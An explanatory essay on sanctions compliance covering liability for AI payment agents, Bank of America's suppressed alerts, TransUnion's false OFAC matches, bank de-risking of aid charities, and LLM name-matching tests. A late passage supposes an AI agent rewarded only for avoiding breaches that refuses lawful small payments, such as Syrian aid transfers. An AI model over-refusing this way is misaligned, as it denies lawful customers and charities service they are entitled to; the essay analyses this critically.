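An outside vendor made the 2023 watchlist error, but OFAC counted the six payments that followed as Bank of America's violations. A firm should expect the same treatment if its AI agent, or the company that sold the agent, makes the error.

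Enzer and colleagues begin with a recent case involving stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. OFAC listed two digital wallets linked to Iran's central bank after US law enforcement and Tether, a stablecoin issuer, froze about $344 million in them. The lawyers ask who would have been liable if an American company's AI agent had paid one of those wallets during a routine task.

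They expect the authorities to look at control, knowledge and benefit. The authorities would ask who funded the agent's wallet, who set its permissions, who controlled the step that approves each transfer, and who could have stopped it. They would also ask who had or could have obtained screening results or other warning signs, and who gained from the payment or from using the agent.

| Party | What increases its exposure |
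|---|---|
| Deployer, the firm that puts the agent to work | Funding the wallet, setting the agent's goals and spending limits, or benefiting from the payment |
| Wallet provider | Holding the customer's assets, approving transfers, setting payment rules, or failing to screen when it could have stopped a transfer |
| Token issuer | Having the power to freeze or destroy tokens or to blacklist wallets |
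| Operator of the underlying payment software | Keeping control of transactions and being able to prevent them |

If the Ohio importer gave an agent a wallet and told it to pay Corvane, the importer would be the first to face liability, because it would have supplied the money, chosen the task and received the parts. Enzer and colleagues do not include the company that built the language model in their scheme. If that company only supplied the model, it would have funded nothing and set no payment limits, so its risk of liability would probably be lower than the importer's.

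The scheme is a prediction about whom the authorities will pursue, and it doesn't replace strict liability. A foreign firm may also be liable if its agent causes an American bank or wallet provider to breach sanctions.

The emphasis on control creates an awkward incentive for providers to give up the power to stop payments, since those that keep it are more exposed to liability. Enzer and colleagues think exposure is probably lower where nobody can alter or control the code, but forbidden payments are also hardest to stop in those systems.

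US law on "electronic agents" offers only limited help. In ordinary agency law, an agent agrees to act for someone else, and it is unclear whether software can agree to anything. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, avoids this problem by defining an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual".

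That definition easily covers a payment agent. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. But the act deals with electronic contracts and records, and does not set out who pays a sanctions penalty. It is useful here mainly because it treats the program as a tool, which leaves responsibility with the people and companies using it. Enzer and colleagues expect enforcers to reach the same result without deciding whether software can consent.

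They also recommend that firms divide the risk by contract. The wallet provider might promise to cover the importer's losses from a failed check, but OFAC could still penalise the importer.

The lawyers suggest screening at each stage, including checking wallets against OFAC's listed addresses, checking the other party's internet location, and using data from firms that link wallets to sanctioned people. These checks would be useful against the Iranian wallets, but they would probably miss Corvane, whose wallet is on no list, unless one of those firms had already linked it to the listed man.

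When Enzer and colleagues wrote in July 2026, no enforcement action had involved an AI agent's payment. OFAC's October cases against Bank of America and Pegasus involved conventional software and human staff. The closest parallel to an AI agent is Bank of America's suppression rule, which released payments without anyone reviewing them. OFAC held the bank responsible under existing law.

### How one fault becomes hundreds of violations

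Bank of America's 403 payments went through only 35 blocked banks, an average of more than 11 per bank. Faulty software can repeat a mistake every time the same facts appear, whereas a tired analyst's mistakes are scattered.

Suppose a listed person attempts 50 payments and each one raises an alert. Reviewers wrongly clear 2 percent of genuine alerts, and the bank blocks the account as soon as one reviewer recognises the person. If every alert gets an independent review, the expected number of violations is 0.02 / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.02. The first payment has a 2 percent chance of getting through, and if it does, the second has the same chance.

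Now suppose software copies the first decision to the other 49 alerts. There is a 2 percent chance that all 50 payments go through, so the expected number of violations is 0.02 × 50 = 1. That is 49 times higher than before, even though the reviewers are just as accurate. In 98 cases out of 100 nothing goes wrong, so a short trial could easily miss the danger.

An AI agent would probably fall between these extremes. A language model's answers can vary, but the same model with the same instructions is likely to reason similarly about similar alerts. Having a second copy check the first may therefore add less protection than having a differently trained model or a person do it. If an agent saves a note saying "Corvane cleared" and relies on it next month, it has in effect created a suppression rule.

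The penalty schedule makes repeated violations expensive even when the sums are tiny. The six transactions, worth $340 in total, were each below $1,000, so each would have carried a schedule amount of $1,000 if the bank had not disclosed them. That comes to $6,000, almost 18 times their total value.

Repeated faults are at least easier to trace once someone finds one. If the firm has recorded why its agent cleared each payment, it can search for every other payment cleared for the same reason. It can also make old clearances expire whenever OFAC changes the list, so that the agent has to check again.

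Finding the fault is harder, because a program that wrongly clears payments produces no alerts about them. A firm can test for this by running a dummy transaction with a newly listed name through the system each day and checking that it raises an alert. This test would probably have exposed Bank of America's vendor error within a day or so of the first missed update in May 2023.

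## TransUnion v. Ramirez: customers wrongly flagged as sanctioned

TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit bureaus, was sued for telling businesses that ordinary customers might be on the SDN List. Bank of America had paid for the opposite mistake, letting blocked parties through.

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. After they agreed on terms, the dealer ran a credit check on the couple. The salesman then told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list", according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (Murguia, 2020). His wife eventually bought the car in her own name.

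TransUnion's report included an alert that the customer's name matched one in OFAC's database. The alert listed two men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. The same report gave the customer's middle initial as L and his birth year as 1976, so comparing the dates would have shown that he was neither man. The salesman refused to check. His refusal is easy to explain, since a dealer loses little by turning away one buyer but can face a heavy fine for selling to someone on OFAC's list.

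Ramirez called the Treasury, which sent him back to TransUnion. Staff there repeatedly told him that his report had no alert, and the copy they mailed him showed none. A day later he received a "courtesy" letter telling him that he was a potential match, but it didn't explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion removed the alert after he demanded it in writing.

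### A search on first and last names

TransUnion launched OFAC Advisor in 2002. A vendor called Accuity compared each consumer's first and last name with OFAC's list and reported a match if the names were identical or similar, such as "Cortez" and "Cortes". OFAC alerts were the only data TransUnion collected by name alone. For tax liens and bankruptcies, it also required an address, birth date or other identifier.

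The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". TransUnion had decided that the Act didn't apply to the alerts because Accuity stored the data. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected that argument in August 2010 in a case brought by a car buyer, Sandra Cortez, and called TransUnion's failure to compare birth dates "reprehensible".

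OFAC, which penalizes companies for missing sanctioned parties, also objected to careless alerts. In October 2010, its officials warned TransUnion that a product without basic checks "can create more confusion than clarity and cause harm to innocent consumers".

TransUnion responded by changing "match" to "potential match" and requiring the first and last names to match exactly. It went on using names alone until 2013.

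### From $60 million to $9 million

Ramirez filed a class action in 2012 for himself and 8,184 others whom TransUnion had wrongly flagged and who had asked for their own credit reports between January and July 2011. The number of people flagged was presumably much larger, because most consumers would have had no reason to ask. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to potential lenders during those months.

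A jury found that TransUnion had willfully broken the Act through its careless matching, incomplete disclosures and failure to explain consumers' rights in the second letter. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages, which don't require proof of a financial loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict but cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory amount, the most it thought the Constitution allowed.

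The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four on 25 June 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The issue was standing, the requirement that anyone suing in federal court has suffered a real injury. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion compared the harm from a false alert sent to a lender to the reputational damage courts have long recognised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021). The 1,853 could therefore sue over the inaccurate alerts, even though TransUnion had by then softened their wording to "potential match". The other 6,332 could not, because an error that stays in a company's files causes no concrete harm.

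The Ninth Circuit had thought the risk of harm was enough for standing, since TransUnion could send out any of the reports at a moment's notice. Justice Thomas, joined by the three liberal justices, also thought the whole class had standing. He called TransUnion's misconduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress", according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

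The two sides then settled. Corley (2022), in *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, approved a $9 million fund for the 1,853 class members and any others who could prove that a third party had received the alert in the same seven months. In the end, 1,939 people qualified.

| Stage | People covered | Amount for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury verdict | 8,185 | $7,337 | About $60 million |
| Ninth Circuit, 2020 | 8,185 | $4,921 | About $40 million |
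| Settlement, 2022 | 1,939 | Just over $2,200 | $9 million, including $4.2 million in lawyers' fees |

More than 6,000 people whom TransUnion had wrongly flagged got nothing.

### What the Supreme Court left alone

TransUnion won on who could sue in federal court, but the Court did not hold that comparing only first and last names was a reasonable procedure. The Third Circuit's decision in Cortez still stands.

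The Congressional Research Service notes, citing Thomas's dissent, that the constitutional limit on standing applies only to federal courts, so people who lack standing there may still be able to sue in a state court.

In November 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, advised in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) that a credit bureau that matches on names alone is not using reasonable procedures. The CFPB withdrew this opinion and 66 other guidance documents in May 2025 because its new policy was not to issue guidance. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) did not dispute the reasoning in any of them, and the Act is still in force.

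### Why nearly every match is false

When TransUnion began requiring exact names, its false-positive rate fell from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, but the company could not confirm that any alert it had sold was correct.

The two facts are compatible because "false-positive rate" has two meanings. It can mean the share of innocent people who set off an alert, which is evidently what TransUnion's 0.5 percent measured, or the share of alerts that concern innocent people, which in TransUnion's case may have been 100 percent. When very few of the people screened are actually sanctioned, the first rate can be very low while the second is very high.

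Suppose a million people apply for car loans and 1 in 100,000 of them is on the SDN List, an invented rate that is probably too high. Ten applicants are then listed. Suppose the search finds nine of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 999,990, or about 5,000 people. Only 9 of the roughly 5,009 alerts are correct, or about 1 in 557.

In general, let *p* be the share of applicants who are listed, *s* the share of listed people the search finds, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is

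*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.00001, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.005, only about 0.18 percent of alerts are correct. Raising *s* to 1, so that the search finds every listed person, would barely improve this. For half of the alerts to be correct, the search would have to flag no more than about 1 innocent person in 111,000, and first and last names can't distinguish people that precisely.

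A birth date can distinguish an innocent applicant from a sanctioned person with the same name. The next table assumes that innocent applicants' birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, and that both the list and the applicant give the right date.

| What the search compares | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar names | 50,000 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Exact first and last names | 5,000 | 9 | 0.2% |
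| Exact names and birth year | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| Exact names and full birth date | Fewer than 1 | 9 | 97% |

The table makes the stricter searches look better than they would be in practice, because it assumes that they all find nine listed people. An exact-name search would miss some spellings, and a listed person could lie about his age. List entries can also be incomplete. The entry for the second man in Ramirez's report gave his birth year as "196*", though that was enough to rule out someone born in 1976.

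Checking the birth date doesn't prevent false matches if the software gives it too little weight. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (2024) describes a common Dutch practice in which the name counts for 70 percent of the score, and the date and place of birth for 15 percent each. A customer who shares a listed person's exact name scores 70 even if neither of the other details matches, so a bank with a threshold of 70 would flag that customer on the name alone.

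False alerts also affect some people more than others. If 500 people in the country are called Sergio Ramirez and one of them is listed, the other 499 can expect a false alert at every dealership that uses the search. Someone with a rarer name may never get one.

### How many bank alerts are false?

Articles about bank screening often state that more than 90 percent of alerts are false. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, a journal article, repeats the figure without giving a source for it. (Its own experiment, on adding language processing to a name matcher, caught more listed names but also produced more false alerts.)

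The claim is probably true, given the arithmetic above, but it isn't much use. "More than 90 percent" covers both a bank where 1 alert in 11 is real and a bank where 1 in 500 is real, which need very different numbers of reviewers. The percentage also depends on how the bank counts alerts, since a payment that matches three list entries might count as one alert or three.

The best official figure is for instant euro payments, which must arrive within seconds. The European Commission (2022) reported that payment providers rejected 9.4 percent of cross-border instant payments because of inefficient sanctions screening, and that 99.8 percent of those rejections were wrong. Providers would have rejected 940 of every 10,000 such payments, about 938 of them by mistake.

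This is worse than a high rate of false alerts, because these payments were refused. An analyst can review an alert on an ordinary wire and release the money, but an instant payment leaves no time for review, so the alert in effect becomes a refusal. The figures therefore shouldn't be applied to ordinary wires. The Commission was also arguing for new legislation at the time, and its impact assessment listed false hits as one of the obstacles to instant payments.

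The EU eventually addressed this problem in Article 5d of its 2024 regulation, which has payment providers check their own customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day instead of screening both parties to every instant payment (KPMG, *What changes will result from the Instant Payment Regulation*, 2025). A customer whose name resembles a sanctioned person's then needs clearing when he opens an account or the list changes, rather than every time he pays someone.

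Reliable figures for the cost of reviewing alerts are even harder to find. The best-known estimates come from companies that sell screening products, such as LexisNexis Risk Solutions. These companies benefit if manual review looks expensive, and they report totals for all financial-crime compliance rather than a cost per sanctions alert.

*Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* puts a global bank's traffic at more than 200,000 transactions a day. If 0.5 percent of them raise an alert and each alert takes ten minutes to review, the bank needs 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 full-time analysts. At $40 an hour, that costs roughly $1.7 million over 250 working days. All of these inputs except the number of transactions are guesses. At TransUnion's earlier rate of 5 percent, the bank would need ten times as many analysts, which would give it a strong reason to drop the customers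 who set off the most alerts.

### A false match can break the law

Credit bureaus have continued to pay for false OFAC matches since the Supreme Court's ruling. CoreLogic Credco agreed to a $58.5 million settlement, according to Midpage's *Fernandez v. CoreLogic Credco, LLC* (2024). The main group had about 705,000 members, who were due around $47 each. Berger Montague, the plaintiffs' law firm, reports in *Rodriguez v. National Credit Center, LLC* that National Credit Center settled for $30 million in 2024 with hundreds of thousands of people it had wrongly matched when they tried to buy or finance a car.

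Missing a blocked person still carries more legal risk than wrongly flagging someone. Liability for a miss is strict, whereas a credit bureau that wrongly flags someone breaks the accuracy rule only if its procedures were unreasonable. The law therefore favours flagging in doubtful cases, but it doesn't excuse a bureau that ignores a birth date it already has.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects consumers, not companies, so Corvane's honest competitors in Dubai could not use it. Its accuracy rule applies to businesses that supply reports about consumers to others, but generally not to a bank that stops a wire after its own check.

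An AI agent that screens consumers and sells the results to dealers or lenders could easily fall within it, though. Labelling every uncertain case a "potential match" would not protect the company running the agent, since TransUnion used the same words. The Act allows statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for a willful violation, plus punitive damages. If a bureau sent dealers the 5,000 false alerts from the exact-name search above and a court found the violation willful, the statutory damages alone would be $500,000 to $5 million.

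## De-risking: lawful customers and charities that banks turn away

TransUnion flagged Sergio Ramirez because his name resembled two names on OFAC's list. Banks that practise de-risking also turn away whole groups of customers whose names don't resemble any on the list, because of where those customers come from or where they send money. This has badly hurt charities that work in sanctioned countries, even though governments often allow them to send aid.

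### A $50,000 transfer to Syria

On 6 February 2023, an earthquake in Turkey and Syria killed more than 50,000 people. Syria was under heavy sanctions, and the US, the EU and the UK each relaxed their rules for six months so that relief money could reach the country. The US and UK used general licences, which are permissions that anyone who meets the terms can rely on without applying.

The St Ephrem Patriarchal Development Committee, a Syrian charity that gets money from European and American aid groups, waited two months for a $50,000 transfer to buy food and toiletries for survivors (Rose, 2023, *Agencies struggling to deliver humanitarian aid in Syria despite sanction exemptions*).

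The money had to pass from the sender's bank through intermediary banks, usually in the US or Europe, to a bank in Syria. Banks at every stage had reservations. Rose does not name them, but Roy Moussalli, who runs the charity, said they did not want to take "a big risk for a small commission". An aid worker in Damascus said that banks refuse transfers when they see the word Syria.

Clothes, blankets, soap and hygiene kits reached survivors late. A second transfer of €80,000 was also delayed, and a third of $200,000 still hadn't arrived in mid-July, more than five months after the earthquake.

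European banks told Rose that they check Syrian payments thoroughly but do not obstruct lawful ones. Each bank's claim could be nearly true and charities could still go without money, because any bank in the chain can stop a payment. If lawful payments to Syria must pass through four banks, and each bank independently accepts 80 percent of them, about 41 percent (0.8⁴) get through.

Some bank policies also rule out lawful payments in advance. KBC, a Belgian bank, said it handles payments to Syria only for existing clients, and never in US dollars, British pounds or Canadian dollars. It would have turned down a dollar transfer to St Ephrem however good the paperwork was.

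The delays also made the payments riskier. A transfer sent in mid-June that took two months would still have been in transit on 8 August, when the American licence was due to expire. Delaney Simon of the International Crisis Group told Rose that banks hesitate to change how they work for permissions that may soon lapse.

### How common the problem is

In May 2023, 33 international aid groups based in Damascus surveyed themselves about the new exemptions. Only 15 percent of respondents, or about five groups if all 33 answered, had noticed transfers from their headquarters improve.

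An earlier study of Syria, *The impact of bank de-risking on the humanitarian response* (2018), drew on interviews with 60 organisations, according to the Charity & Security Network, a Washington group that campaigns for nonprofits' access to banking. Its researchers estimated that de-risking had cut the cash available to aid groups at any one time by at least 35 percent, and that this money stayed out of reach for three to five months longer than in the past.

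Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* cites a 2015 World Bank study finding that about 28 percent of remittance companies, which send migrants' money home, had no access to banking services. It also reports that 62.5 percent of nonprofits, including some running programmes for the US government, faced obstacles to financial services in 2020.

| Evidence | Who it covers | Finding | Main limit |
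|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 2015 | Remittance companies and their agents | 28% of companies and 45% of agents lacked banking services | Does not isolate sanctions |
| Syria study, 2018 | 60 organisations | At least 35% less cash available, for three to five months longer | Relies on interviews with the affected groups |
| Nonprofits, 2020 | Nonprofit organisations | 62.5% faced obstacles | An "obstacle" may be a short delay or a closed account |
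| Damascus survey, 2023 | 33 aid groups | 15% saw transfers improve | Small and internal |

These numbers can't be combined into one rate, and charities have a reason to stress the problem. But the surveys are consistent with what individual aid groups describe, and measuring only closed accounts would understate the harm. Hall writes in *New OFAC Licenses Facilitate Humanitarian Transfers* that late and cancelled transfers have overshadowed account closures. One aid group kept its bank account but cancelled a programme to help rural Afghans through the winter because the money reached its local partners after winter had ended.

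### Sanctions, money-laundering rules or low profit?

Congress told the U.S. Department of the Treasury to work out why banks turn away lawful customers and charities. The department concluded that profitability is the primary factor (*Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy*, 2023).

Low profitability explains less about de-risking than it seems to. According to Compliance Chief 360's *Treasury Issues ‘De-Risking Strategy’*, the Treasury thinks the factors that influence profitability include the cost of money-laundering checks, regulatory burdens and unclear expectations from regulators. If a bank drops a charity because the required checks cost more than the charity pays, low profit and regulation are not separate causes. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* complained that the Treasury had downplayed the government's own role. Consumer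 Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* also criticized the Treasury's explanation, as its title indicates.

The causes are easier to separate when a government removes one of them. When the EU relaxed its Syrian sanctions in 2023, the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid group, received euros in Syria for the first time in years, so sanctions had been blocking some payments. Most groups in the Damascus survey noticed no change, though. This suggests either that something else was stopping their money or that banks didn't trust a six-month exemption, but the survey doesn't show which.

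Venezuela provides better evidence about money-laundering rules. In 2026 OFAC issued several licences to support the country's economy and earthquake relief, but one, General License 57, expressly leaves banks' money-laundering duties in place, according to Mondaq's *OFAC expands Venezuela sanctions relief*. A bank could follow the licence and still face a penalty from FinCEN. The Charity & Security Network's *C&SN Bi-weekly Newsletter* (2026) says this uncertainty often keeps banks away from transactions that OFAC has authorised. In July FinCEN promised not to penalise certain violations connected with authorised services in Venezuela, which suggests it saw a problem too.

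Low profit probably matters most for small customers, wherever they send money. Most remittances go to countries that are not under broad sanctions, such as India and Mexico, so sanctions are unlikely to explain most of the World Bank's figures.

Syria may soon provide clearer evidence of whether current sanctions cause banks to refuse payments. By September 2026 the United States had removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The Charity & Security Network counts that listing among the last major sanctions hurdles. If banks still refuse payments there in a few years, current US sanctions will be a poor explanation.

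### What a refusal costs the bank

After American authorities fined Standard Chartered, HSBC and BNP Paribas billions of dollars over sanctions violations, Standard Chartered refused to transfer $50,000 for Christian Aid. The British charity had found local partners and was about to start feeding hundreds of displaced people in Syria, according to Gulf Times' *Why banks like HSBC won’t transmit money*.

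A bank might refuse a charity's transfer even if it believes the charity, because checking the transfer can cost more than the bank earns from it. Suppose the bank earns $50 on a $50,000 transfer, and an analyst paid $40 an hour needs three hours to check the recipients and the licence. The check costs $120, so the bank loses $70 even if the payment is lawful.

If checking were free, the risk of a penalty could still make the payment a bad deal. Under OFAC's schedule, a non-egregious violation of this size that the bank did not disclose has a base penalty of $100,000. A 1 in 2,000 chance of paying that wipes out the $50 fee. In general, the bank makes money only if

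*f* > *c* + *pL*,

where *f* is the fee, *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance of a penalised violation and *L* is the loss it would bring.

The formula does not include the charity's loss. If the blankets don't arrive until spring, the bank pays nothing. The formula also explains why banks refuse whole classes of customers, since judging each case costs *c*. A bank that rejects everything involving Syria saves the $120 and avoids the risk.

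Banks can fairly point out that they did not write the overlapping American, European and British rules, and that under strict liability regulators may penalise them even after an honest check. Serving these customers safely also takes work. To build a payment channel into Afghanistan for its humanitarian clients, Citi says it used a correspondent bank that specialises in emerging markets, relied on that bank's link to a selected Afghan bank, and put the arrangement through extra checks.

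Big aid groups are easier to serve than small ones because a bank can spread the cost of such a channel over many large transfers. Big groups can also do more of the work themselves. The Norwegian Refugee Council employs someone full-time to work on bank transfers, which a charity waiting for $50,000 could hardly afford.

A bank could charge a higher fee, but small charities may not be able to pay it. *Mitigating Financial Access Challenges*, a set of proposals from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests giving banks incentives to serve nonprofits and getting donors and recipients to share the risk. Both ideas address the formula directly, unlike telling banks to be less cautious.

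### The law that protects a cautious bank

Customers whom a bank wrongly shuts out may be unable to win a lawsuit against it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, no one is liable in court for anything done or omitted "in good faith in connection with the administration of" the Act or its regulations.

The Ninth Circuit's *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026) shows how much this covers. In 2019 Nia, a customer, gave the bank a form connected with his application for permanent US residency. The bank once described the form as permanent proof of residency but later treated it as temporary, according to Tampa Free Press' *Federal appeals court shields Bank of America from lawsuit*. When the expiry date the bank had assigned to the form passed without an update, the bank restricted his account and eventually closed it.

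Nia sued for discrimination based on national origin and citizenship. The sanctions on Iran apply to people who ordinarily live there and do not require banks to monitor customers or close accounts because of nationality, according to Global Sanctions' *US appeals court judgment on IEEPA liability shield* (2026). Nia therefore argued that the protection should cover only what the regulations required. In April 2026, the court unanimously rejected this argument and held that the Act protected the bank.

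This result is defensible because a bank would have no safe choice if it could lose a lawsuit for stopping a payment and pay a penalty for allowing it, and Congress presumably wanted banks to take sanctions seriously. But the protection mostly covers banks that refuse payments or customers. A bank acting in good faith has a defence if a customer sues over a closed account, but can still face an OFAC penalty if it keeps the account open and the customer turns out to be blocked.

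It also weakens official guidance that banks can be less restrictive. The National Iranian American Council complained in 2024 that banks often ignored Treasury guidance that they need not restrict the accounts of Iranians who ordinarily live in the United States, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). In the Ninth Circuit's western states, *Nia* makes it hard to sue a bank that restricts such an account in good faith under a sanctions policy.

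A bank that drops a charity only because it is unprofitable isn't administering sanctions, so it probably couldn't use the clause as a defence. It would seldom need to, because banks are generally free to turn away unprofitable customers.

### Do licences and promises work?

A general licence can make a payment lawful, but no bank has to process it. OFAC issued two licences for aid to Afghanistan on 24 September 2021, a month after the Taliban took power. One let aid groups, the UN and others deal with the Taliban where humanitarian work required it, according to the Charity & Security Network (2021).

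The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Financial access in Afghanistan* (2022) found that only a limited number of aid groups' transfers had gone through since August 2021. Intermediary banks with American business repeatedly rejected such transfers. From Britain, the working route was through Crown Agents Bank, mostly to a single Afghan bank. It was open only to certain larger groups, case by case. Devex's *Sanctions and banks make it a struggle to get money into Afghanistan* reported that banks remained reluctant even after the UN Security Council adopted a humanitarian exception.

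One country's permission may not be enough. ACAMS's *As humanitarian crisis grows, UK NGOs struggle to send funds to Afghanistan* notes that an OFSI licence would protect a firm only from British enforcement. A dollar payment from London would still have to satisfy an American bank.

Licences help a little. Ashleigh Subramanian-Montgomery of the Charity & Security Network told Rose that the American earthquake licence had encouraged banks to send money to Syria. General License 57 for Venezuela has a more useful design because it reduces the cost of checking, *c*, as well as *p*. It lets a bank rely on the sender or recipient to comply with the licence, unless the bank knows or has reason to know that they have not.

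Regulators can also tell a particular bank or customer, in a comfort letter, that they don't object to a proposed payment. This should reassure a nervous bank more than a general licence does, because the letter covers the specific payment. But comfort letters usually stay private, so outsiders can't easily tell how often they work.

FinCEN's *Statement of Enforcement Policy in Support of Venezuela's Economic Recovery* (2026) is close to a public comfort letter for a whole industry. In it, FinCEN promises not to act against banks over money-laundering violations that result from authorised services in Venezuela, unless the violations are knowing, willful or intentional. To qualify, a bank must have a compliant programme, follow OFAC's rules, and have had no final enforcement action over similar violations in the previous 24 months. Bank of America, which FinCEN fined in October 2026, appears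 to fail the last condition.

The promise covers services provided between 27 July 2026 and 29 January 2027. That is about six months, as long as the window that failed to persuade many banks in Syria. A bank that spends three months approving a new payment channel would have only about three months left to use it under the promise.

Wider reforms have not solved the problem either. The UN Security Council has adopted broader humanitarian exceptions, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has revised its recommendation on terrorist sanctions. In December 2026, the Charity & Security Network said aid groups still faced exclusion and de-risking despite these changes.

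### The fair-banking order

President Trump's order of 7 August 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), says that banks should base decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". But its definition of "politicized or unlawful debanking" covers only restrictions based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business that the bank disfavors for political reasons. The definition does not cover de-risking by a bank that rejects Syrian aid payments because they are expensive to check. The order also gives customers no right to sue.

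By early 2025, before the order, two bank supervisors had stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", the risk that serving someone will look bad. One was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the other was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). After the order, they made this binding in a rule (Federal Register, 2026), effective from 9 June 2026. However, the rule restricts only the agencies and, as the FDIC (2026) points out, imposes no obligations on banks. It also leaves rules on rejecting sanctions-related transactions and accounts unchanged.

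The OCC also reviewed the nine largest national banks under the order. In the review, announced in September 2025, it examined nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. On 14 October 2026 it reported that all nine had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have denied or limited service because of customers' beliefs or lawful business (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said he was not confident that the banks' own changes would be enough. He also said, "We are not forcing these banks to serve every customer."

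The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved against debanking the same week (Compliance Week, *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report*, 2026). Critics saw a political motive in the OCC's report and argued that reputation risk is a real concern for banks (Compliance Week, *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report*, 2026).

None of this has done much for humanitarian charities. The OCC (2025) listed nine restricted sectors in its preliminary findings, including coal, firearms, tobacco, private prisons and digital assets, but not aid groups. The final review stops in September 2025, a month after the order, so it can't show whether the order has improved anyone's access to banking.

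Other parts of the Treasury are pushing banks the other way. On 15 October 2026, the day after the OCC's report, FinCEN asked banks to report possible Iranian abuse of religious charities, according to *Treasury Sanctions Iraqi Bank and Iranian Offshore Lenders* (2026). One warning sign was a charity that seeks donations but appears to provide no charitable services. FinCEN has a legitimate reason to look for such groups. But a bank with a small Shia charity as a customer now has to watch it for signs of Iranian influence without rejecting it for its religion, and may decide that a $50 fee isn't worth the trouble.

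### An agent that only avoids breaches

An AI agent whose developers reward it only for avoiding violations would have even more reason than a bank to turn customers away, because it wouldn't earn a fee for serving them. Suppose one of 1,000 payments is illegal. Agent A refuses them all. Agent B approves 990 of the 999 lawful payments and has a 95 percent chance of stopping the illegal one. If the score counts only illegal payments that get through, A does better, with zero compared to an expected 0.05 for B.

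Over-refusal, which means refusing a lawful request because it resembles a forbidden one, is probably worst for the customers banks already turn away. No firm would keep an agent that refused every payment, since its suppliers would complain within days, but it might not notice an agent that refused only small, unusual payments that are hard to check, such as St Ephrem's.

Training an agent on a bank's past decisions could make de-risking worse. If the bank rejected most transfers that mentioned Syria, the agent could closely match those decisions by learning to reject every transfer that mentions it. Training on the bank's records would seldom correct this mistake, because refusing a payment doesn't reveal whether it would have been lawful.

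An agent that looks only for names on lists would also block some lawful payments to parties it had correctly identified as sanctioned. In 2023 the EU exemption made it easier for aid groups to pay their phone bills to Syriatel, a sanctioned company with the best coverage in Syria. Before paying such a bill, the agent would have to read the exemption, confirm that it covered the payment, and check that it would still be in force when the money arrived.

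If many banks use the same model, a customer refused by one could be refused by all of them. If three banks each refuse half of lawful Syrian payments and decide independently, a charity that tries all three has a 1 in 8 chance of being refused every time. If all three use the same model with the same instructions, that chance could be close to 1 in 2.

The same technology could help these charities by making checks cheaper. If an agent cut the cost of checking the $50,000 transfer from $120 to $10, the bank would earn $40 before allowing for penalties, instead of losing $70. The bank could then expect to profit from accepting the payment if the chance of a $100,000 penalty remaining after the check were below 1 in 2,500. An agent that aims only to avoid breaches would still refuse, because its goal doesn't include the $40 or the food the money would buy.

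## Tests of language models at matching names and linking companies

A cheaper check would help a charity like St Ephrem only if it were accurate. Researchers have tested language models fairly thoroughly on deciding whether two names or records refer to the same party, which is one part of screening. They have tested them much less on finding out who owns a company, which is the part that matters for Corvane.

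### The Federal Reserve study

Banks mostly compare names with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are, much like the letter-counting rule used earlier for Dmitri Veslenko. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board tested whether language models do better than fuzzy matching.

The researchers took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four texts: an identical copy, a different way of writing the same name or address, a similar text that meant something else, and an unrelated text. For "Havin Bank Limited", the two harder texts were the variant "Havin Bank Ltd" and the similar but different "Haven Banking Co." OpenAI's GPT-4o helped write the harder texts, and the researchers reviewed them in small batches. This gave 2,756 pairs, half of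 them true matches.

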